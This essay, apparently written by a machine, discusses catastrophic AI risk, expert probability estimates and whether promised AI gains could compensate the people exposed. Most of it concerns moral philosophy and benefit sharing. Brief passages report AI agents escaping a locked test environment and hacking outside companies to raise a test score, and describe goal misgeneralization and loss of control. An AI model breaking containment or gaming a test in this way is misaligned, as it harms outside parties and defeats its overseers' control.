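# Who bears catastrophic AI risk and who is promised its benefits

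## Catastrophic AI risk, its gains and the question of who is owed

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes death or collapse on a very large scale, up to human extinction. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, raise that chance by building more capable systems. Everyone alive bears the risk, and so will people not yet born, though some stand to lose far more than others. The profits from this work go mainly to shareholders. Several companies, founders and politicians have promised to share some of the gains. Whether those promises could count as repayment for the danger depends on who receives the money.

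### Who builds frontier AI

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform many kinds of task instead of one specific function. The same system can summarise a document, write software and operate a computer. Developers do not write rules for these tasks. They feed a network of simple processing units vast amounts of data, and a training program adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the output is wrong. Developers do not specify the resulting behaviour in advance and cannot fully predict it, which is the source of much of the worry about AI risk.

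Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations try. The frontier company staff who published an open letter in July 2026 worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller firms, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). China is the other large producer. Of the twelve language systems Bengio and colleagues give as examples, five are Chinese, three are American, and one each comes from Canada, France, South Korea and Switzerland. Universities and governments have mostly stopped competing. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by a Stanford index.

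### What people fear

In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025), who chaired the safety report, sorts the new dangers by who holds the power: destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs.

Weak actors could cause chaos if AI systems helped them make biological weapons they could never have made alone. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They argue that the danger rises in proportion to that number, and that AI assistants could multiply the number many times over. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-discovery system's scoring to reward toxicity. Within six hours, the system had generated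 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. Making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules, though, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much the need for materials still holds attackers back. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues explain that this requires systems that can undermine human control, tend to do so, and run where they have the opportunity, such as in a power grid or on a cloud computing platform. The harmful tendency can arise without malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. Training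 had produced a goal that nobody intended, and the agent pursued it competently. In a much more capable system, the same kind of error could be dangerous because being switched off or corrected would interfere with the goal.

Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems could not bring about such a scenario. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the break-in as an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The incident extended evasion and attack from the laboratory to other people's computers, but it was nowhere near a permanent loss of control, because OpenAI could still pause its training afterwards.

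Concentration of power could be catastrophic without killing anyone, so a forecast that counts only deaths will miss this danger. A government or company with the best AI systems could use them to permanently subject the rest of the population to surveillance, censorship and repression. Hendrycks and colleagues call a catastrophe existential if humanity could not recover from it, which includes a permanent dystopia as well as extinction.

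### How likely informed people think it is

The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which questioned a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at prediction) in May and June 2026. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), counts an event as a catastrophe only if more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) dies within five years. The panel gave separate answers for "slow progress", where AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and "rapid progress", where by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

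| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarizes this as a fivefold increase in risk from faster progress. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. In the rapid case, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so AI would account for most of that risk. Even a 2% chance of losing a tenth of humanity means at least 16 million expected deaths at today's population, and a 10% chance means at least 80 million.

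The same panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Survivors, courts and insurers would remain after a disaster of that size, so ordinary liability law could at least attempt to deal with it. On concentration of power, experts saw roughly a one-in-four chance, assuming rapid AI progress, that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies become authoritarian by 2040.

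A larger but older survey, conducted in 2023, asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, 1,321 answered this question, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers, and anyone who wants to base a payment on the risk would have to choose between the two figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group behind the survey, defends the 5% by pointing out that four different wordings produced similar medians, one of them 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that speculation about extinction draws attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and other harms that AI already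 causes.

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of about 50% before the talks, ten times the researchers' figure, but these people had chosen to attend. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. The survey found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample must hold both views. The views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

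Field found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a tool that its owners can switch off, and the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. The first group knew less of the safety literature. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Field infers that people are less concerned because they don't know the literature, but the cause could run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

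There is no way to check any of these numbers before the event. Bengio and colleagues give no probability for loss of control, saying only that expert opinion "varies greatly". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects individual guesses that run from the computer scientist Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" to the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Some of the people quoted mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the chance at 10% to 20%, calls such estimates "just making a wild guess". The estimates are too rough to calculate exactly what people are owed for bearing the risk, but treating the risk as zero is hard to justify, because that takes confidence which most of the people surveyed lack.

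### What developers and their staff have said

Some of the higher estimates come from inside the companies. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and many of the field's best-known scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Field). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly". He was more interested in the other 75%, in which things go "really, really well", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*.

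In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them well and were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) under control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger considers the current risk low, and the 10% refers to future systems without proper safeguards, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*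 (2026).

Coxon's post drew over 100 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that more senior people had issued much the same warning several times since 2023, and that a message can spread for reasons unrelated to its truth. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and some readers took it for marketing. But many others in the industry share the concern. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter, quoted in Willison (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signatories wanted the means to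 slow down if that ever becomes necessary and did not ask for a halt.

These statements deserve no more trust as forecasts than the expert panel's. They matter morally because a company whose leaders publish double-digit odds of disaster and keep building cannot later claim that it did not know it was putting people in danger.

### The gains, and what repayment means

The same experts also expect large benefits. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expert gives a 35% chance that by 2040 AI matters about as much as electricity did, and a further 35% that it matters more, on the scale of agriculture or beyond. Of the experts, 57.5% expect its effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of capital,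 and they cite an estimate that it could boost growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Most debate about AI concerns how large the gains and dangers are, and Chesterman finds the question of who will get which "less commonly articulated".

Four terms help in asking who is owed. A *risk externality* is a risk that an activity places on people who take no part in it and did not agree to it. If a trader stores fireworks in the cellar of a block of flats, the families upstairs bear a risk externality. *Compensation* is a benefit given to someone because of a burden placed on them, and sized to that burden. The trader would compensate the families by paying each of them for every month they live above the fireworks, with the ground floor paid most. *Benefit sharing* is any effort to spread gains more widely, for whatever reason, as when the trader spends some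 of the profit on a party for the whole street. A *pledge* is a public promise by a company, its founders or a politician to pass on part of AI's gains, and it may or may not be binding. The trader would make a similar promise by telling a residents' meeting that a tenth of next year's profit will go to good causes.

AI development closely fits the description of a risk externality. Most people have no say in it, even through their governments. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations review that found more than a hundred states were party to none of the prominent international efforts to govern AI. The researchers Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn base their Risk Compensation Principle on the idea that people exposed to a risk have a claim even before any harm occurs.

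The timing of payment matters more with AI than with fireworks, because after extinction nobody is left to pay or be paid, and after a seizure of power nobody can make the winner pay. People therefore have to be repaid before a catastrophe, or in futures where none happens and the gains arrive. Who would have to be paid, and in what shares, for the gains from AI to compensate people for the risk?

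## What compensation for risk demands of its recipients

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that everyone exposed to the danger should get some of the gains. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds a superintelligent machine, she shares the risk, although she takes no part in the project and nobody asked her. They conclude that fairness requires her to share the benefits too if things go well.

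### The argument from Azerbaijan

The first premise is that the arrival of superintelligence would carry some risk of destroying humanity. Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence may be coming and ask what would follow. But the reasoning applies to any AI project that adds to a stranger's chance of dying, even if it falls short of superintelligence.

The next claim is that the risk reaches all humans, whether or not they take part or agree. This is true by definition for extinction and roughly true for smaller catastrophes.

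The argument depends mainly on the premise that, in fairness, someone who shares the risk of a project should also share its benefits. Bostrom and colleagues barely defend this premise because they take what they call a "vector field" approach. They ask in which direction the special circumstances of superintelligence should shift people's policy views, wherever those views start. Their conclusion therefore applies only to people who already give fairness some weight.

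People who accept the premise can still read it in two ways. The girl may be an involuntary business partner, who carries part of the downside and should get the same part of the upside. Or she may be owed enough to make up for the project having made her less safe. On the first reading, her share grows with the profits and has no ceiling. On the second, which is the only one that describes compensation in the strict sense, the amount depends on how much danger she bore and stays the same whether the developers make a fortune or go bankrupt.

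The paper's wording does not settle which reading is intended, and it gets weaker as the paper goes on. The girl should receive a "commensurate portion" of the benefits. A few lines later, AI development should provide "a reasonable degree of compensation or benefit-sharing" to everybody it endangers. The closing list of policy goals, under the heading "universal benefit", requires only that everybody get "some share", which a dollar each would satisfy. One reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, turns this into the much stronger claim that everyone should get "proportional benefit", which is the partnership reading with the size of the share specified.

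Bostrom and colleagues think that policymakers overlook risk externalities outside AI as well, so they propose a general Risk Compensation Principle. Under this principle, policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging payment for people put at risk by someone else's activities. The payment is for the probability of harm, so people receive it whether or not the harm occurs. The case for it is strongest where nobody could pay in full afterwards, for instance because the victim is dead or the culprit has no money or insurance. The principle is modest, since policymakers need only consider payment, and Bostrom and colleagues warn against charging innovators for the risks they create while ignoring the good they do to others. But extinction fully meets the condition for the strongest case, because no one would be left to pay or be paid.

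### Two villages

Suppose a factory keeps a tank of explosive chemicals beside the village of Millbrook, where 1,000 people live. Each year the tank has a 1-in-1,000 chance of blowing up and killing them all. The villagers would accept this risk for $2,000 a year each, or $2 million in total. The factory makes $10 million a year. Its generous owner spends $3 million a year on a school and a clinic in Highfield, a village out of reach of any blast.

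The owner's gift to Highfield was larger than Millbrook's whole bill, but nobody in Millbrook has received anything, so the owner's debt to Millbrook is as large as before. The recipient requirement is that compensation must reach the person who bore the burden, not merely someone deserving.

The requirement follows from the definition of compensation. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), his defence of a minimal state, Robert Nozick writes that something compensates person X for an act by Y if receiving it leaves X no worse off than if Y had never acted and X had received nothing. The definition compares two possible positions of the same person. A clinic in Highfield does not improve the position of anyone in Millbrook, so by this definition it compensates nobody for a risk imposed on Millbrook, however much it cost.

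Small changes to the story show what the requirement demands. If Highfield is much poorer, the clinic may do more good there than cash would do in Millbrook. That is a real reason to give to Highfield, but the owner would be giving away money he owes to Millbrook's villagers. If he pays the $2 million to Millbrook's mayor, who keeps it, he has compensated one villager about a thousand times over and the other 999 not at all. If every villager freely signs the money over to Highfield, he has met the requirement, because each of them had the money to give. A majority vote to do so would not be enough, since the villagers who voted against it would still bear the danger without compensation. If he sends $2,000 to every person in the country, including everyone in Millbrook, he meets the requirement but spends far more than he needs to.

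Everyone bears the risk of an AI catastrophe, so any benefit goes to someone who bears that risk. But the benefits can fail to reach everyone. A scheme that reached 99% of humanity would still leave more than 80 million people bearing the risk without compensation, however good the benefits were for everyone else.

Nozick's definition also compares X's situation with how X would have fared if Y had not acted, but X might have been heading for trouble anyway, a problem he admits to setting aside "shamelessly". AI developers have an interest in this problem, because each can say that if it stopped, a rival would create the same danger, so its own work leaves the girl no worse off. Suppose two factories each keep a tank beside Millbrook, and either tank could destroy it. Each owner could say that the other tank would endanger Millbrook anyway, and Millbrook would get nothing from either. The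 sensible comparison is with a Millbrook that has no tanks, so the owners owe compensation jointly.

### Paying for danger and paying for damage

Most law on dangerous activities makes someone pay after harm occurs. In Millbrook this would achieve very little. In 999 years out of 1,000 the tank does not explode, so there is no damage to pay for. In the remaining year the villagers are dead and the factory is destroyed. Relatives who live elsewhere could sue, but the owner would have little left to pay them with. The factory kills one person a year on average, but the villagers would never receive anything under a rule that compensates only for damage.

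Some lawyers would replace lawsuits with no-fault compensation, in which a fund pays injured people without requiring them to prove who was at fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports substantial scholarly support for using this with AI, where it is often hard to establish what caused a harm and who was responsible. There is less support for governments underwriting such funds entirely, because taxpayers would cover the losses while companies kept the profits and had less reason to be careful. The exceptions are cases where the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits from it. A no-fault fund could help injured survivors, but it cannot compensate the dead, and it gives nothing to people who were exposed to the danger but not hurt.

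If people lose nothing from a risk that leaves them unhurt, a girl who lives a long life untroubled by AI has no claim to compensation. Philosophers call the risk she faced "pure", meaning that it never turns into harm and she never knows about it. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2022), argues that such a risk is not a harm. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, argues that it can be. Both accept, for the sake of argument, that harming someone means setting back their legitimate interests.

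In one of Rowe's cases, Beth owns a lottery machine with twenty balls, wired to a loaded gun that points at Adam, who is sitting unaware on a park bench. If ball 13 comes out, the gun fires. Suppose a perfect predictor can tell, once the machine starts, that ball 13 will not come out. A guardian of Adam's interests who heard this prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, so the risk itself cannot have been bad for Adam. A probability that exists only in Beth's mind is even less plausible as a harm, because one person's belief does not interfere with anyone else's interests.

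Stefánsson replies that the relevant probability is what an ideal reasoner would believe given all the facts that anyone could know. On this view, risk is a feature of the world. Heat can make it unsafe for Beth to go for a run, and a hidden heart condition can set back her interest in safety even if she never finds out about it. If the predictor could know that ball 13 would stay in the machine, then the true chance of it coming out was zero and Adam never faced a risk.

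This answers the example, but it makes the risk very hard to measure. Where perfect prediction is possible, every chance is either zero or one and pure risk disappears. Otherwise, the girl's true risk is whatever an ideal reasoner would believe it to be, and surveys of AI researchers record the beliefs of people who are far from ideal reasoners. Other philosophers doubt that harm explains why risk matters morally. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, holds that risk is harmful in at most a small range of cases, so its moral importance must come from something else. Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, concedes that the dominant view is that people exposed to a risk suffer no harm, but defends the position that an unwanted risk can harm them.

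The claim to payment probably holds whichever side of this debate is right. Rowe allows that creating a risk can be wrong even where the risk is not a harm, and the guardian in the lottery case suggests a way to set the amount. A real guardian would have no perfect predictor and would know only that one ball in twenty would fire the gun. That guardian would pay a great deal to have the gun pointed elsewhere, and would want at least as much before agreeing to leave it where it was. That sum measures Adam's burden before the draw, but there is nothing sensible to measure afterwards, because he is either fine or dead. So anyone setting compensation for risk has to judge whether the recipient is "no worse off" at the time of the danger, not by how things turned out.

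Nozick's chapter on risk asks whether people may cross the boundary set by someone's rights if they pay compensation, or whether others may forbid them to cross it at all. He considers "independents", people who insist on punishing wrongdoers themselves and might punish the wrong person. He suggests that a protection agency may stop them before they make a mistake if the probability of one is high enough. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he adds that the agency must then compensate the independents it stops.

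In that arrangement, the money goes to those who lose the freedom to endanger others. By the same reasoning, a government that banned a risky AI project might owe the project's developers something. If the government let them continue, the girl in Azerbaijan would have the claim to compensation instead. Paying her would settle what the developers owe her if they continue, but not whether they may continue without her consent.

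### Could pay and does pay

Economists often judge policies by the Kaldor-Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. The factory passes easily, since it makes $10 million and Millbrook's bill is $2 million. It passes whether the owner pays Millbrook, builds clinics in Highfield, or spends all the money on himself.

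This looks perverse, but it has a defence that is reasonable for roads and poor for catastrophic AI risk. A government makes thousands of decisions, and the family that loses from a new road may gain from the next hospital. Over time most people should come out ahead, and taxes and benefits can look after those who don't. But no later policy can make up for extinction, and no world tax authority exists that could find the girl in Azerbaijan and top up her income.

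Nozick's definition, by contrast, requires X to actually receive compensation and be no worse off afterward. Forecasts of enormous economic growth from AI can show at most that the winners could pay. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, in which 5% of output would give every human being a basic income of $40,000 a year. This suggests that compensation could be affordable, but not that anyone will receive it. Bostrom and colleagues also argue for such an income on grounds that would hold even if AI had never endangered anyone. Once a tiny fraction of total wealth can do so much good, they argue, the most important thing is that the rich do not give zero.

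### Other reasons to share the gains

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) opens with a story that shows the difference between sharing and compensating. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps. They kept the forceps secret for more than three generations to help their business, and women and babies died whom the invention could have saved. The Chamberlens had not put those women in danger, so they owed them no compensation for risk, but most people would still say that they should have shared the invention.

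Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh give five arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. The first is that human rights entitle people to the technology they need for basics such as food, health and education, but this claim ends once they have these things. The second is that developers ought to do something extraordinarily good if they would give up little by comparison. This argument applies to any benefit and has no upper limit.

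The third argument concerns luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that technology should help even out such differences. The fourth is that AI draws on a "global tree of knowledge". Developers use centuries of other people's science, along with the work of today's miners, teachers and taxpayers, and all these people should get something back. Since nobody can trace who contributed what, the practical answer is to benefit everyone. The last argument is that people cannot opt out of the rules of the world economy, which leaves many of them in poverty, so companies that do well under those rules share a duty to repair the results.

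Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, find three motives behind calls from governments, companies and international bodies to share AI's benefits. Some want to speed up growth in low- and middle-income countries, where most of the world's nearly 700 million extremely poor people live, and to protect workers who lose their jobs to AI. Some want poorer countries to be able to build and regulate AI themselves rather than depend on foreign systems. The leading AI states also have their own aims, such as winning allies, opening markets and getting other countries to sign up to safety standards.

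| Ground for sharing | Set out by | Who has a claim | How much | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Gabriel and Kasirzadeh | People with unmet basic needs | Enough for a minimally decent life | Yes, once needs are met |
| Global benefit | Gabriel and Kasirzadeh | Anyone the technology could help | All the good that developers can do at small relative cost | No |
| Circumstances of birth | Gabriel and Kasirzadeh | People with worse prospects because of where they were born | Enough to make life chances fairer | No, while unchosen inequality lasts |
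| Tree of knowledge | Gabriel and Kasirzadeh | Contributors, in practice everyone | A fair return, larger for larger contributions | None stated |
| Global economic institutions | Gabriel and Kasirzadeh | People living under unjust global rules | What a just world economy would give them | Depends on the theory of justice |
| Growth and development | Dennis and colleagues | Poorer countries and displaced workers | Enough to speed growth and meet development goals | Fades as the goals are met |
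| Technological self-determination | Dennis and colleagues | Poorer states that depend on foreign AI | Computing power, training and know-how | Ends when they can manage alone |
| Geopolitical aims | Dennis and colleagues | States whose cooperation is useful | The price of that cooperation | Its value to the giver |
| Exposure to risk | Bostrom and colleagues | Everyone whom AI endangers | Enough to offset the danger | Yes, full compensation |

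The limits in the table follow from what each motive is meant to achieve. Dennis and colleagues describe the three motives but set no limits on them.

None of the first eight grounds rests on exposure to risk. A girl in a comfortable village in Norway would die in an AI catastrophe just as surely as the girl in Azerbaijan, but she has little or no claim on most of the grounds in the table, because her basic needs are met, she was lucky in her birthplace, and her country is rich. The tree of knowledge argument would give her some claim, but because of what Norwegians have contributed, not because of the danger she faces. If AI were perfectly safe, the five moral arguments and the case for helping poorer countries would be just as strong, while the claim based on exposure would disappear.

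The geopolitical motive also involves risk, but it concerns the risks recipients could create rather than those they bear. Leading states might offer benefits to countries that adopt safety rules or stay out of a race to build dangerous systems, and could withdraw the benefits if those countries stopped complying. A village girl creates no risk, so she cannot offer to reduce it in exchange for benefits. If the payment compensates her for the risk she bears, it cannot depend on how her government votes or whose chips it buys.

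Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the argument from exposure, listing "the imposition of risk" among further considerations that they had no space to develop and saying that payment is "potentially owed" to those affected. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says in one sentence of a footnote that all people share some level of risk from AI development, so all should share the benefits. Belfield adds that many international agreements look more like "deals". Under the treaties on biodiversity, for example, poorer countries can be seen as trading their genetic resources for a share of the benefits, and they might bargain over AI with their data or with their help in preventing misuse. This is quite likely right as a prediction, but deals distribute benefits according to bargaining power, which people do not gain by being in danger.

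### Promises that pay only if AI goes well

Bostrom and colleagues would give the girl her portion "if things turn out well", so she would get nothing in the outcomes where AI kills her. This can look backwards, because insurance pays when the loss happens, as fire insurance does when a house burns down.

The reply is that no arrangement can pay anyone after extinction, so this is not a particular fault of this one. The girl's claim is for bearing the chance of death, and a large enough payment in the futures where she survives can make up for that chance. Crews on nineteenth-century whaling ships worked on similar terms. They took a share of the catch when the ship came home, and a sailor who drowned collected nothing. The sailors knew this when they signed on, but the girl has not agreed to any terms, so somebody has to estimate what share she would have accepted.

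Paying only on success does raise the price. Let p be the chance that AI kills her, and L the sum that stands for how bad this would be for her, so that her expected loss is p × L. A payment that she gets for certain has to be worth that much. A payment B that she gets only if she survives is worth (1 − p) × B in expectation, so it has to be larger:

B = p × L / (1 − p)

This adds about a twentieth to the bill at a 5% risk, adds a third at 25%, and doubles it at 50%. There is also a limit to how much a payment can improve someone's life. At a 10% risk, the good future has to be better for her than life without AI by at least a ninth of what she would lose by dying. At 50%, the improvement has to be at least as large as that whole loss, and it is hard to see what sum of money could achieve that.

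For moderate risks, trust is a bigger problem than this arithmetic. If there is only an even chance that the developers keep their promise, the payment has to double again, a larger increase than any risk below 50% would require. Dennis and colleagues warn that AI states could break their commitments and leave countries that had planned around the money worse off than before. Bostrom and colleagues themselves expect that existing agreements might weaken in the turmoil of such rapid change.

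The reply also works only for extinction. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, many survivors would be injured, bereaved or ruined, and a promise tied to AI's success would lapse just when they most needed the money. To cover those outcomes, someone has to pay before or after the disaster. If the developers paid the girl today, she could spend the money whatever happened next, but they have far less to give now than they hope to have if they succeed.

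## Who is exposed to the risk

Compensation is proportional to the burden, so setting it requires estimating how much danger each person is in. A person's *exposure* is the probability of each harm times how bad that harm would be for them. A *risk bearer* is anyone whose chance of serious harm goes up because of AI development, whether or not the harm ever happens. Everyone alive is a risk bearer, including the people causing the risk, but some are in much more danger than others.

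The probability of extinction is the same for everybody, although a child would lose more years of life than a pensioner. In a smaller catastrophe, who survives would depend partly on where people live.

### Pandemics, blackouts and failed harvests

The influenza of 1918–20 killed about 0.2% of people in Scandinavian countries and nearly 8% in parts of India, according to *Mortality and morbidity burden associated with A/H1N1pdm influenza virus*. Differences in income explain much of the variation between countries. *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (2006) applied the 1918–20 pattern to the world of 2004 and estimated 62 million deaths, 96% of them in the developing world. This estimate may understate the danger to rich countries. It implies that their death rate would be a third of what it was in 1918, which the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson called "perhaps a rather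 optimistic conclusion", according to CIDRAP's *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million*.

During COVID-19, much of the inequality came from access to vaccines. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) estimates that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in that year, or 63% of the deaths that would have occurred without them. In the poorer countries that the vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX set out to supply, the share was only 41%. Devex reported that fewer than 1% of the prevented deaths were in low-income countries, the poorest group. If each of these countries had met COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021, vaccines would have saved 45% more lives there. Three years into the pandemic, 55 in every 100 people in high-income countries had received a booster, compared with one in 100 in low-income countries, according to the Center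 for Global Development.

Younger populations gave poor countries some protection from COVID-19. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) used age, sex and existing illness to predict that 0.11% of infected people would die in western sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. The African figure is a lower bound, because it assumes hospitals as good as those in rich countries. Levin, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues found that an infected person in a developing country was about twice as likely to die as someone of the same age in a rich one, but that younger populations roughly cancelled this out. An engineered virus that killed the young as readily as the old would remove that protection, while the difference in medical care would remain.

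A worldwide loss of electricity could hit rich countries harder than poor ones. Cyber-attacks or a pandemic could cause one, according to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023). Modern farms depend on machinery, fertilizer and pesticides, all made by industries that need electricity. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how regions would cope with global catastrophes, predicts that places using few of these inputs would keep producing about as much food as they do now. Many smallholder farmers live in such places. Chesterman notes that 750 million people have no stable electricity supply, and they would have less to lose if the grid failed.

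Which countries are most exposed changes again if harvests fail. According to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), the United States would be one of the countries best able to cope if all crops died at once and never grew back, because it stores much more food per person than most and has a broad industrial base for making substitutes. If AI helped to start a nuclear war and smoke then blocked the sunlight, island nations in the Southern Hemisphere might suffer less than other places, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*. Even so, estimates of New Zealand's crop losses range from 8% to 61% across models of various nuclear winters.

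Poor countries are probably more exposed to a deadly pandemic, and to a food shock if they have small reserves, but parts of them may be less exposed to a long blackout. Adjusting payments to each country's risk would therefore require a forecast of which catastrophe AI is most likely to cause.

Courts usually hold careless people responsible for an injury even when the victim's existing weakness made it worse. Someone who carelessly knocks down a man with an unusually thin skull has to pay for the fractured skull, even though most people would have got up with a bruise. By the same reasoning, a developer that helped cause a pandemic should pay for the extra deaths in a poor country with weak hospitals, even though it did not create that weakness. The case against AI developers is stronger, since they know in advance where health care is poor.

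### When equal payments are fair

Suppose AI creates a 1% chance of a pandemic that would kill 2% of people in a rich country and 6% in a poor one. The pandemic alone gives each person in the rich country a 0.02% chance of dying, and each person in the poor country a 0.06% chance. The chance of extinction has to be added to both. (The sums ignore the tiny overlap, since nobody can die twice.)

| Chance of extinction | Total risk in the rich country | Total risk in the poor country | Poor country's risk compared with the rich country's |
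|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.52% | 0.56% | 1.08 times |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 2.3 times |

Suppose the two countries have equal populations and everyone gets the same payment, set to the average risk. In the first case, people in the poor country get 96% of the payment that would match their exposure, which is close enough given how rough the estimates are. In the second case, they get 71%, while people in the rich country get two-thirds more than the payment that would match theirs. Equal payments therefore suit a risk that is mostly extinction.

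The example assumes fairly mild inequality in pandemic deaths between places. If the death rates were instead 0.2% and 8%, as in 1918–20, the worse-hit place would have 1.16 times the other's risk in the first case and 7.5 times in the second.

Which case is closer to the truth depends on the probability of extinction, which is disputed. AI researchers' median answer for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%. If extinction were that likely, the pandemic would need an 83% chance of happening for a person in the poor country to face one and a half times the risk of a person in the rich one. People who consider extinction far-fetched but worry about engineered viruses should expect much less total harm, with a larger share of it in the places where a virus would kill the most people.

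The gap between the two countries is 0.04 percentage points in both rows of the table, because extinction adds the same amount to each country's risk. A scheme could therefore pay everyone equally for the risk of extinction and add a supplement for local dangers, which could be calculated without first settling how likely extinction is.

### People who help to create the risk

Some people who bear a risk also help to put others at risk. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, by the legal scholar George Fletcher (1972), offers a way to judge their claims. Tort law decides when someone who harms another person has to pay. Fletcher argues that victims have a right to payment when the risk that injured them was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks they imposed in return. He calls such a risk *nonreciprocal*. For example, a pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who do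 nothing to endanger the pilot. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so their risks are *reciprocal*, and neither owes the other anything for a collision unless one of them flew carelessly.

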